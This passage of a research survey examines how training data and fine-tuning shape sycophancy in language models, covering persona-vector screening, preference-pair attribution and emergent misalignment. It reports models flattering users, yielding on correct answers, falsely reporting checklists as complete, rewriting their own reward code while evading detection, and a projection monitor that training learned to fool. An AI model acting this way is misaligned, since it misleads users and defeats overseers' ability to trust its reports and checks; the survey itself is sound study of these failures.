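Here *v* is the persona vector and *a* gives the average activations over a reply. If *v* has length 1, the score is the training reply's projection minus that of the model's own reply. In the two-number model used earlier, a training reply at (6, 3) has a projection of 6 and the model's own reply at (4, 2) has one of 4, so the difference is 2. If the model already wrote replies at (6, 3), the difference would be 0. The training reply would be just as sycophantic, but imitating it would teach the model nothing new.

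A vector that measures a trait badly can't predict shifts in it, and sycophancy is one of the harder traits to measure. *Neural Transparency* used model-written system prompts that called for each trait at five levels of strength, then checked how well the level explained the projection onto that trait's vector. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variance for empathy, formality, toxicity and two other traits, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, even though a direct instruction should be the easiest case.

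### Why the score might work, and an outside test

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, connect the projection difference to influence functions, an older and much slower method. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Kowal and colleagues take the behaviour to be the activation along a trait vector *v*. After a common simplification, the influence of an example becomes

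influence = *v* · *Mg*

where *g* describes how training on the example pushes the activations, and the matrix *M* describes how a push learned on the training prompt carries over to a test prompt. Leaving out *M*, and approximating *g* by the gap between the training reply and the model's own reply, gives the projection difference.

Without *M*, the score does not depend on the test prompt, so what a model learns from a maths problem counts equally when the prompt is about politics. Such a score should work best when the training data resembles the situations where the trait matters.

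Kowal and colleagues tested this on four datasets, covering opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics. Half the replies in each dataset were flawed. They ranked the examples by score, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained the model and had a judge rate its traits.

For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, the projection difference beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets and was the best of the four methods compared on opinions and medical advice. In Llama-3.1-8B, a simpler score that leaves out the model's own reply worked well on the same two datasets. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference, 57 seconds with the simpler score and 1,161 seconds with influence functions.

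The scores did worse when Kowal and colleagues used them to predict malice from mathematical errors. The simpler score sometimes failed to pick out the flawed examples at all, and the projection difference became less reliable than the slower methods. This fits the missing *M*, since a mathematical error has little in common with a malicious reply.

Screening succeeded in this test, but the test was fairly easy because half of each dataset had been deliberately written to be bad. Ordinary training data rarely contains such a clearly separate group of bad examples.

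### Tracing a behaviour back to preference pairs

Preference data needs a different comparison, because each example contains two replies. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from an interpretability company, describes a method for finding the pairs that taught a model a particular behaviour. It starts with prompts on which the model's replies changed during preference optimization, and computes a behaviour vector:

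*b* = (1/*N*) Σ [*a*(*p*, *r*₁) − *a*(*p*, *r*₀)]

For each of the *N* prompts *p*, *r*₀ is the reply from before preference optimization and *r*₁ is the reply from after it. Each preference pair, with preferred reply *y*₊ and rejected reply *y*₋, gets its own vector:

*d* = *a*(*x*, *y*₊) − *a*(*x*, *y*₋)

The earlier version of the model reads all the replies, so every difference comes from the text. The score of a pair is the cosine similarity between *b* and *d*. It is high when the preferred reply differs from the rejected one in the same way that the model's new replies differ from its old ones.

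The researchers used the method on OLMo 2 7B, an open model that had begun to comply with harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They built *b* from 150 such requests and ranked all 378,000 preference pairs. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping the preferred and rejected replies reduced it by 78%. A language-model judge and a gradient-based method both reduced it less at that scale, though they did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs.

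Part of this success comes from the data. In the five top-ranked pairs, the preferred reply complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused, so a person reading them could have guessed what the model would learn from them. The method also can't forecast a new behaviour, because it needs replies from a model that has already gone through the training. It can therefore only help a developer who is willing to train again.

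### Scoring whole training sets

Yang and colleagues, whose benchmark results for three model families appear earlier, also used a sycophancy vector to ask where these models' sycophancy came from. They built the vector from multiple-choice questions in which one answer matched the user's opinion. Then they had the final version of each model read samples from nearly every stage of its own training data, and scored each example *x* as

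*s*(*x*) = (*a*(*x*) − *μ*) · *v*

where *v* has length 1 and *μ* is the average activation over all the sampled data. A score of 0 therefore means that an example is typical of that model's training data. The table gives the average for each stage. Mid-training is a further round of pre-training on better text. The figures are comparable within a column but not between columns.

| Training data | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
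|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | −0.069 | −0.077 | −0.034 |
| Mid-training | +0.020 | −0.021 | not scored |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Preference pairs | +0.025 | +0.066 | +0.001 |

OLMo 3 was the only model family whose preference data scored higher than its fine-tuning data. Supervised fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference optimization, and each family's four highest-scoring datasets were all fine-tuning datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models were probably most exposed to sycophancy during supervised fine-tuning.

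They also state that the scores aren't causal proof, and there are two reasons to agree. They didn't retrain any model without the high-scoring data, as Goodfire did to check its ranking. Their formula also subtracts the average of the training data, not the reply the model would have written anyway, so an example may score high for something the model already does.

The vector may also capture things other than sycophancy. The highest-scoring datasets tended to contain invented personas, named people such as "Mr. Johnson" and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. The questions used to build the vector all begin with a user's biography, so some of the score may reflect personal, subjective writing. The vector also had little effect in OLMo 3, where steering towards sycophancy raised the judge's score on open-ended prompts by only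 0.8 points, compared with 26.5 in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3.

The benchmark results provide a rough test of how well the scores predict changes in sycophancy. In all three families, preferred replies had higher average projections onto the sycophancy vector than rejected ones. The scores therefore predicted that preference optimization would increase sycophancy in every benchmark comparison, but it did so in fewer than half. The predictions were more accurate for opinion mirroring, the form of sycophancy used to derive the vector. Mirroring rose in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 and stayed flat in SmolLM3.

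OLMo 3's opinion mirroring rose most, by 11.7 points, during reinforcement learning, its final training stage. The data released for that stage contains prompts and rewards but no replies, so Yang and colleagues could not score them. No method that relies on training replies could have predicted the rise from the released data.

### When neutral-looking pairs raise sycophancy

Screening is hardest when no single training example looks sycophantic. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found such a case in the training of OLMo-3-7B, described in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then objected in one of eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning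 and 32% of the time after preference optimization.

The roughly 260,000 preference pairs contained no obvious examples that rewarded giving in to the user. Only 4% were conversations with more than one turn, and 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. In those 11, both replies did what the user asked, and the preferred one was simply better. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred replies and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one reply endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred 10.6% of the time. Anyone who screened this data by reading it would have expected sycophancy to stay the same or fall.

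Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the models that wrote the replies. For about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The student model learns to favour text that the larger model would write and the smaller one wouldn't. It may then pick up other differences between the two, including habits that never appear in the data.

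They express this as a formula. If the preferred teacher gives in at a rate *s*₊ and the rejected teacher at a rate *s*₋, the predictor of the student's sycophancy is

ln(*s*₊ / *s*₋)

Across many pairs of teachers, the log-ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy (R² = 0.76). For example, Qwen3-32B abandoned correct answers 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B did so 0.6% of the time, which gives a log-ratio of about 3.1. The logarithm is a natural choice for preference optimization because the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of how much more likely the preferred teacher is than the other teacher to write a reply.

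Reversing the labels, so that the small model's replies became the preferred ones, produced the largest change. Training on the two-teacher pairs alone gave a rate of at least 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the labels reversed.

The contrast between the two replies seems to matter more than the preferred replies. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone raised the rate to only 21%, while six other methods that train on contrasts matched or exceeded the original effect.

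### How strong is the teacher explanation?

The fit depends heavily on one teacher. Of the 16 pairings in the paper's detailed results, six include Qwen3-0.6B, which almost never gave in. The other ten give an R² of only about 0.18. A lower R² is expected because their log-ratios cover a much narrower range, but it means the formula predicts poorly when the two teachers are fairly similar.

The size or quality of the teachers may also explain some of the effect. The student that learned to prefer Qwen3-14B's replies over Qwen3-4B's gave in 24.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the student that learned the reverse preference, even though Qwen3-14B itself gave in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%). With two OLMo 2 models, however, preferring the smaller, more sycophantic model led to the higher rate, 17.9% compared with 11.9% for preferring the larger one.

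The reversed-label result is also less impressive than it looks, because that training damaged the model. Its accuracy on the full set of test questions fell from 56% to 39%, and Blank and colleagues could find no answer in about a fifth of its replies. The model also hadn't learned to stand firm in general, since it still gave in 82% of the time when the user's objection named a specific wrong answer.

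The main finding, a rise from 12% to 32%, holds only for vague objections. OLMo-3-7B already gave in to the more specific ones 97.5% of the time before preference optimization, and 96.7% afterwards. Averaged over all 17 objections tested, the rate rose from 42.5% to 54.6%.

An experiment on Tülu 3 is better evidence for the teachers' role. Training on its official preference data, which a judge model had assembled from many models' replies, lowered the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but had Qwen3-32B write the preferred replies and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. Training on this data instead raised the rate to 27%, with no loss of accuracy. Since the prompts were the same, the difference came from the choice of teachers or the method for picking replies.

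### Why filtering failed

Blank and colleagues also filtered OLMo 3's data with Goodfire's ranking method, but removing as many as 60,000 of the highest-scoring pairs didn't reduce sycophancy.

They changed one detail of Goodfire's method by having each version of the model read its own replies, whereas Goodfire had the earlier version read both versions' replies. Their behaviour vector therefore mixes changes in the text with changes in how the model processes text, while the vectors for the pairs reflect only the text. This may have made the ranking worse.

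A different method also failed, so this probably isn't the main reason for the failure. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs by how much a system prompt about yielding to social pressure raised the likelihood of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. With OLMo 3's own training settings, the top 25,000 pairs produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones. 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect. If almost any 75,000 pairs are enough, removing 60,000 from a set of 260,000 still leaves 200,000, far more than needed.

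In tests to choose that system prompt, telling OLMo 3 that it yields to social pressure raised the rate at which it abandoned correct answers by 16 points, while telling it that it was "extremely sycophantic" and always agreed with the user raised the rate by only 0.8 points. The usual persona vector comes from prompts much like the second one. In this model, such a vector might contain very little about giving way under pressure, and a forecast based on it could completely miss a change in that behavior.

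A forecast for the dataset as a whole may still be possible, because a difference too small to rank individual pairs might show up in an average over 260,000 of them. Yang and colleagues found that preferred replies in OLMo 3's data had higher projections on average. But they found the same in Tülu 3's data, and training on that data made the model give in less often.

### One dataset, several answers

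In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same preference data and obtained much better forecasts, though not for sycophancy in general. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that tend to appear together and measured how much more often each group was active in preferred replies than in rejected ones. They then trained the model and measured how its replies had changed.

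The predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes, but 58% when the forecasts were about a particular kind of reply to a particular kind of prompt. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the drop to how rare each kind of prompt is, often only about 0.1% of the data.

The 90% figure covers all groups of features, many of which concern formatting, refusals or an assistant-like tone, so it doesn't show that the method predicts sycophancy that well. The researchers also measured the changes on prompts taken from the training data, where predictions are most likely to be accurate.

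Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the team expected preference optimization to increase sycophancy overall, but general sycophancy tests showed almost no change. The prompt-specific forecast, however, pointed to an exception. When users sent pseudo-profound or meaningless questions about physics, the trained model praised them, while the earlier version had replied neutrally. None of the general tests would have revealed this, so here the training data was more informative than the benchmarks.

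Although the researchers knew what caused the physics flattery, the average reduction from their best intervention wasn't statistically significant. Changing the reward to discourage sycophancy in general only returned sycophancy to its level before preference optimization, and stronger versions of this change made the model less accurate. The researchers had no such trouble making the model more playful, and suggest that a dataset needs enough clear examples of a trait before anyone can adjust how much of it a model learns.

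Three teams have measured how preference optimization on this data affects sycophancy. Blank and colleagues found that sycophantic agreement more than doubled in OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues, using different questions and rebuttals, found that caving in the same model rose by only 3.3 points. Bhalla and colleagues found little change in Llama on a mixture of tests. Different base models may explain some of the disagreement, but not the gap between the two OLMo 3 results. Whether a forecast of "sycophancy" for this dataset turned out to be correct would therefore depend on which team's results were used to check it.

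### When training targets the judge's score

Monitoring can fail as well as screening. The researcher who tested the layer-20 sycophancy vector by steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also trained that model with reinforcement learning, to see whether the projection would follow its behaviour. In every training question, the user claimed that the wrong one of two answers was right. One version of the model earned a reward only for answering correctly. Another lost reward when a judge thought that it deferred to the user:

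reward = correct − judge's score / 100

Here "correct" is 1 or 0 and the judge's score runs from 0 to 100. A third version also lost reward for a high projection onto the sycophancy vector. The table shows how each version differed from the original model on 200 new questions.

| Reward | Correct answers (points) | Judge's score | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +3.5 | −2.97 | −0.06 |
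| With judge penalty, first run | +5.0 | −4.43 | +0.292 |
| With judge penalty, second run | +8.0 | −7.48 | +0.216 |
| With judge and projection penalties | +0.5 | −1.69 | −2.76 |

Under the judge penalty, the judge's score fell while the projection rose. If the projection reliably tracked sycophancy, it should have fallen too.

The rise is small, however. The original model's projections varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 2.22, so a rise of 0.292 is about 0.13 standard deviations. If the projections follow a bell curve, a reply that was average before training would move to about the 55th percentile of the original model's replies. A random reply from the trained model would have a higher projection than a random reply from the original about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed.

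The result is still statistically significant (p < 0.001) because the researcher compared both versions on the same 200 questions, which cancels much of the variation between questions. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.45 for the rise, or 0.06 to 0.20 standard deviations, so the rise is probably real but very likely small. A second run that differed only in its random seed gave a rise of about 0.10 standard deviations, and both runs showed rises at all five layers the researcher checked.

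The rise may also have little to do with sycophancy. The original model showed almost the same rise (0.32) when given the trained model's replies, so the cause was the wording of the replies, not a hidden change in how the model processes text. The vector reflects praise as well as agreement, while the judge rated only deference to the user's belief. A reply that corrects the user in slightly friendlier words would therefore lower the judge's score and raise the vector measurement. The trained model also answered more questions correctly, even though the user always argued for the wrong answer. The judge's score was probably the better guide to behaviour in this case.

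The third version shows more clearly that the projection can mislead. Its projection fell by 2.76, or 1.24 standard deviations, while the judge's score barely moved and accuracy stayed almost the same. A developer who watched only the projection would have concluded that sycophancy had fallen sharply. The judge's penalty was capped at 1 but the projection penalty had no upper limit, so the model gained most by lowering its projection. Other weights for the two penalties might have worked better, but the researcher didn't try any.

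These results suggest that a projection stops being a useful monitor once it becomes part of the reward, though they come from one small model and one kind of question. They don't contradict the 2025 study's claim about fine-tuning on example replies, because training a model to imitate sycophantic text differs from training it with a reward.

### When to trust a forecast

Forecasts are most reliable when the replies a model learns to imitate visibly show the trait and come from situations like those where people will use the model. The opinions and medical advice in Kowal and colleagues' test met both conditions. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* shows that this advantage can disappear with more ordinary data. The researchers fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3, looked for the examples behind various new behaviours, removed them and trained again. Their methods for finding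 these examples worked when they had planted misaligned examples in the data. For most behaviours that arose naturally, no method beat removing examples at random.

One of those behaviours was telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training examples contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 10% of examples that the methods ranked highest didn't make the model use the phrase less. Much as in Blank and colleagues' study, the model seems to have learned the behaviour from data that doesn't show it.

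The forms of sycophancy can change separately, so a forecast should target one form. For example, a developer worried about wrong medical answers should build the vector from replies that give in to false medical claims, then check its forecasts against a test of the same behaviour.

With preference data, it makes sense to test the teacher models as well as the text they produce. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing preferred and rejected replies from models with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by having a judge select them from a large pool. This should prevent the most extreme results, but it won't give a precise forecast, because the log-ratio works poorly for similar teachers.

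A trial run on a sample of the training data can detect a shift in sycophancy that isn't apparent from reading the data. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, training on 10,000 random two-teacher pairs raised the rate of abandoned answers only from 12.5% to 14.3%, which a developer could easily dismiss. Training on 20,000 pairs, still less than a tenth of the full dataset, raised it to 17.9%, a clear warning.

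## Does narrow training on other faults bring sycophancy with it?

OLMo 3 became more sycophantic after training on data that contained almost no visible sycophancy. Training on a different fault, such as wrong answers or unsafe code, might have a similar effect. Such training can change a model's behaviour far beyond the fault in the data, but the best-known studies of it measured malice rather than sycophancy. Later studies that measured both found that sycophancy often rose along with other faults, though less predictably than hostility or invented facts did.

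### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Nature* published their study, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in January 2026. The training data paired 6,000 Python coding requests with code that contained security holes. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the replies contained no warning about it.

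The model then misbehaved on topics unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied in answer to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misconduct that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples.

The usual test has eight open questions, including "How do I make a quick buck?" and an offer to grant the model one wish. The result is the share of coherent answers that a judge model rates as misaligned. Questions like these reveal hostility or recklessness but little about sycophancy, because the user makes no false claim and shows no work that the model could overpraise.

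Betley and colleagues also trained models on data in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Those models showed no emergent misalignment, so learning to write insecure code isn't enough to cause it. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational.

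After narrow training, a model can misbehave much more often when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful replies. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt required answers in a Python template. Another version was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. It gave misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" 8.7% of the time, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. A standard sycophancy test could likewise miss a change that appears only in situations resembling the training data.

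### What changes inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) traced the effect to particular features of GPT-4o's activations. They first showed that training on wrong advice produces the effect as well as training on insecure code does. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers, each time in one of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to get money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice stayed aligned.

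To find out what had changed, the team used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at a middle layer into 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment without making more than 10% of replies incoherent.

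OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the strongest feature the "toxic persona". In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime pilots boasting about attacks on civilians and a fictional schemer planning a forced marriage. In chats, it is active on prompts meant to get around a model's rules by giving the model a new persona. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code, but reduced it less after fine-tuning on bad legal advice.

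The study's main misalignment score counts malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so flattery and false agreement don't affect it. The ten features offer only indirect evidence about sycophancy. Several respond to sarcasm and one to scathing reviews, which suggests a character more likely to mock users than to flatter them. But the researchers selected features for their effect on malicious answers, so a flattery feature could also have become more active without being among the ten.

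The features also had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. Separately, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests. Its main misalignment score stayed at 0%, but it more often confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have, and more often invented facts about events after its training. Dishonesty and fabrication can therefore spread without open malice. When several faults increase together, several features may have changed.

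*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar changes in four open models. Sarcasm features rose there too, but so did features for deception and manipulation. A manipulative character might well use flattery, unlike a merely hostile one.

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens the model's ordinary assistant character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the features whose activity fell most. One of them is most active at the marker that opens every assistant reply. Restoring its activity reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Subtracting such features from the original GPT-4o often did little to make it malicious, so losing the assistant character doesn't seem to cause malice by itself.

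The follow-up didn't measure sycophancy, and the effect on it is hard to guess. One of the ten features that best restored alignment responds to supportive, empathetic advice, which may accompany flattery in ordinary replies. Most of Shah and colleagues' models agreed with users more as the default assistant than when playing a character, so weakening the assistant persona might make a model more harmful but less sycophantic.

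### Characters that aren't malicious

Narrow training can also produce a character with no particular moral fault. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained models to give 19th-century names when asked for a bird species. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), this made a model generally act as if it were from the 19th century. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that the effect was broad in GPT-4.1, much weaker in an open model and not significant in Qwen3-8B.

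*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) shows one way to test whether a model speaks as a 19th-century character. The test includes questions such as what year it is and where a seriously ill person should go, and a model passes if it mentions things like telegraphs or Queen Victoria. A model could mention these while being either deferential or blunt, so this kind of test doesn't measure sycophancy.

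The bird-name result makes it more plausible that a model could pick up sycophancy from unrelated data. If a model can infer a whole historical period from a list of birds, it might infer a whole kind of assistant from careless or servile answers. But the results were weak in open models, and most research on sycophancy vectors uses open models, many of them small, so the effect may be weak there too.

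### Do malice, sycophancy and fabrication rise together?

The 2025 persona-vector study tracked all three traits during fine-tuning, so it might show whether they rise together. But neither VentureBeat's coverage nor The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* gives scores for all three in the same model after training on flawed answers.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) builds on the study's work with flawed mathematics and describes the result more specifically, as an increase in evil after training on invalid solutions. It mentions no rise in sycophancy.

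Their own experiments used wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports that contained no harmful content. They sorted these answers into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while a very wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. After training on the wrong mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst.

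Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then measured how far the trained models had shifted along eight persona vectors. The largest shifts were in dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and sycophancy shifted less. This is some evidence against a strong link between flawed answers and sycophancy, but the models were answering 50 neutral questions, which gave them little opportunity to flatter or give in. The measurements were also projections onto the vectors, not ratings of sycophantic behaviour.

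Sycophancy stood out in a second experiment, which taught the model one false fact at a time, such as that Britain had voted to stay in the European Union. The training answers came either from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, or from a model given a coherent story in which the claim was true. The first set of answers caused more misalignment. Of the eight vectors, only sycophancy distinguished the two sets for all seven facts checked, with the first set scoring higher. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues warn that the vector may have detected only compliance, since the instruction to assert a falsehood without qualification already calls for it.

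Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared behaviours directly in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then measured eight kinds of misconduct, including sycophancy. They removed test questions from the same subject area as the training data, and when a dataset directly taught one of the eight behaviours, they left that behaviour out of that dataset's results.

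If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before training and *r*′ the rate afterwards, their measure of the change is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A model whose sycophancy rate rises from 20% to 40% has a shift of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, because it has moved a quarter of the way from its starting rate to 100%. The table shows the shifts for four behaviours, averaged over the datasets, and the change in average score on three tests of ability.

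| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Deception | Hostility to humans | Ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.438 | 0.730 | 0.641 | 0.462 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.127 | 0.406 | 0.446 | 0.354 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.223 | 0.320 | 0.408 | 0.235 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.116 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.241 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.005 | 0.271 | 0.583 | 0.254 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.173 | 0.262 | 0.334 | 0.244 | +0.6 |
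| Gemma 4 31B | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.425 | 0.066 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

Sycophancy rose clearly in five of the eight models, and the other three faults rose in all five too. So training on other faults can raise sycophancy, malice and fabrication in the same model, but it doesn't always do so. Gemma 3 4B became more hostile, more deceptive and more prone to invent facts, but hardly more sycophantic.

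Across the eight models, the shifts in sycophancy and hallucination have a correlation of about 0.89. Most of that comes from three models at the extremes. Ministral changed a great deal on both measures, while the two newest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, hardly changed on either. Among the other five, the correlation is only about 0.2. Some models are easier to corrupt than others, which makes any two faults look related. Qwen3.8 27B may have changed little because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

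The 104 individual combinations of model and dataset show a similar pattern. The misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions explained 79% of the variation in hostility and 77% in hallucination, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. A model with a high misalignment rate has probably become more sycophantic too, but the rate is a poor guide to how much. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the unexplained variation may be due to chance differences between training runs.

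### Why would a hostile character flatter?

A hostile character has no obvious reason to please anyone. If hostility and sycophancy rise together, the cause may be a more general "bad assistant" character, a loss of reliability, or a judge that scores a poor reply badly on every trait.

The judge's halo effect is unlikely to explain Domingues and colleagues' results. Each behaviour had its own scoring rubric and its own set of about 400 test questions. The hostility and sycophancy scores therefore come from different replies, and a bad impression of one reply can't lower both. The researchers also averaged the results of two judges from different model families.

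Unreliability is harder to rule out, because the sycophancy rubric compares replies with a reference answer or known fact, and a model that had forgotten facts might look sycophantic. But this doesn't seem to be the main cause, since Qwen3 8B became more sycophantic while its ability score rose slightly, and Gemma 3 4B's score fell 5.9 points with almost no increase in sycophancy. Fine-tuning in general isn't the cause either, because models trained on the same prompts with sound answers showed almost no rise in misconduct. However, Ministral's ability score fell 6.7 points, so its large rise in sycophancy may partly reflect a loss of competence.

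A model can also become less reliable without losing knowledge. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments, the trained models gave wrong answers in open conversation but still tended to choose the true answers in multiple-choice questions. Such a model might endorse a user's false claim because it has learned to say false things, not because the user believes the claim. Researchers could distinguish these causes by comparing the model's error rates when the user does and doesn't state the false belief, as the Oxford researchers did for models trained to be warm.

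Some of the joint change may also come from the loss of earlier training. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised one trait at a time in three models and measured the effect on 23 others. Whichever trait they targeted, Qwen3.5-9B tended to show less care for the user and refuse fewer harmful requests, moving back towards its base version. Training on data meant to elicit no particular trait caused a smaller shift of the same kind. Judging by how Yang and colleagues' base models differed from the finished ones, this drift could make a model give in to users more but flatter them less.

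The "bad assistant" explanation fits the broad rise across faults and the weakening of the helpful-assistant features. But if one such character were responsible, sycophancy should rise wherever the other faults do, and in Gemma 3 4B it didn't. There is also evidence that the character isn't consistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others still identified as aligned.

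Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. In their experiments, models gave more evil answers to questions whose internal representations were closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. If sycophancy follows the same rule, training on bad medical advice should make a model more likely to endorse a patient's false belief than to overpraise a poem.

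Hunter and colleagues' results suggest another possibility, that sycophancy belongs to a self-serving character instead of a hostile one. They looked for groups of traits that rose and fell together across all their altered models. Sycophancy fell into a group with narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking and power-seeking. Spitefulness and punitiveness belonged to a different group, in which they rose as agreeableness and care for the user fell. The same three groups appeared in all three models. A character that wants influence has more reason to flatter people than a spiteful one does.

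This is the most direct evidence about which faults accompany sycophancy, but it has several weaknesses. Hunter and colleagues altered the models with prompts, examples and rewards that showed a chosen trait, rather than with flawed answers. Their statistical method makes groups as separate as possible, which can exaggerate the distance between sycophancy and spite. Boasting and flattery may share an exuberant style. The results also don't show that agreeableness and sycophancy are unrelated, because fine-tuning failed to raise agreeableness in two of the three models.

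Researchers could test whether training on wrong answers makes a model self-serving or careless by scoring praise and agreement separately. A self-serving model should praise users more and accept more of their mistakes, while a careless one should accept more mistakes without praising users more. Domingues and colleagues use a single score with reference answers, which probably captures agreement better than praise, so it can't distinguish the two.

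## Does training on sycophancy spread to other misconduct?

Training a model on insecure code or wrong advice often makes it more sycophantic. If a single bad character were behind all these faults, training a model to please users should also make it dishonest or harmful in other ways. The best-known experiment on this question found such a spread, but the worst misconduct was rare and appeared only after the researchers had trained the model on a series of increasingly serious offences. In the most direct test, training on sycophantic agreement alone changed the model's other behaviour very little.

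### From political agreement to reward tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues asked whether a model that learns to cheat in small ways goes on to cheat in serious ones. They trained a model on four increasingly serious tasks and tested it on a fifth.

The first task rewarded the model for agreeing with a user's politics. In the second, the model was rewarded for giving high ratings to deliberately bad poems that a user hoped would get them into graduate school. In the third and fourth, which were two versions of the same job, the model had to check whether every item on a list had been completed before an expensive experiment. Some items were incomplete, but the model was rewarded for reporting that they were all done. In the fifth, the user asked how many rounds of training had taken place. No file contained the answer, but the model could edit the code that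 calculated its own reward.

After training on the first four tasks, the model sometimes rewrote that code. It both rewrote the code and evaded detection in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. Not every case looked like a serious scheme. In one, the model raised its reward, said it had had enough fun and went back to the original question.

The tampering can't be attributed to sycophancy alone, because by then the model had also learned to falsify checklists. The checklist tasks are themselves partly sycophantic, since the user says that a missed item would be upsetting and so wants to hear that everything is done. Rewriting the reward code doesn't please the user, and the misconduct barely spread to it.

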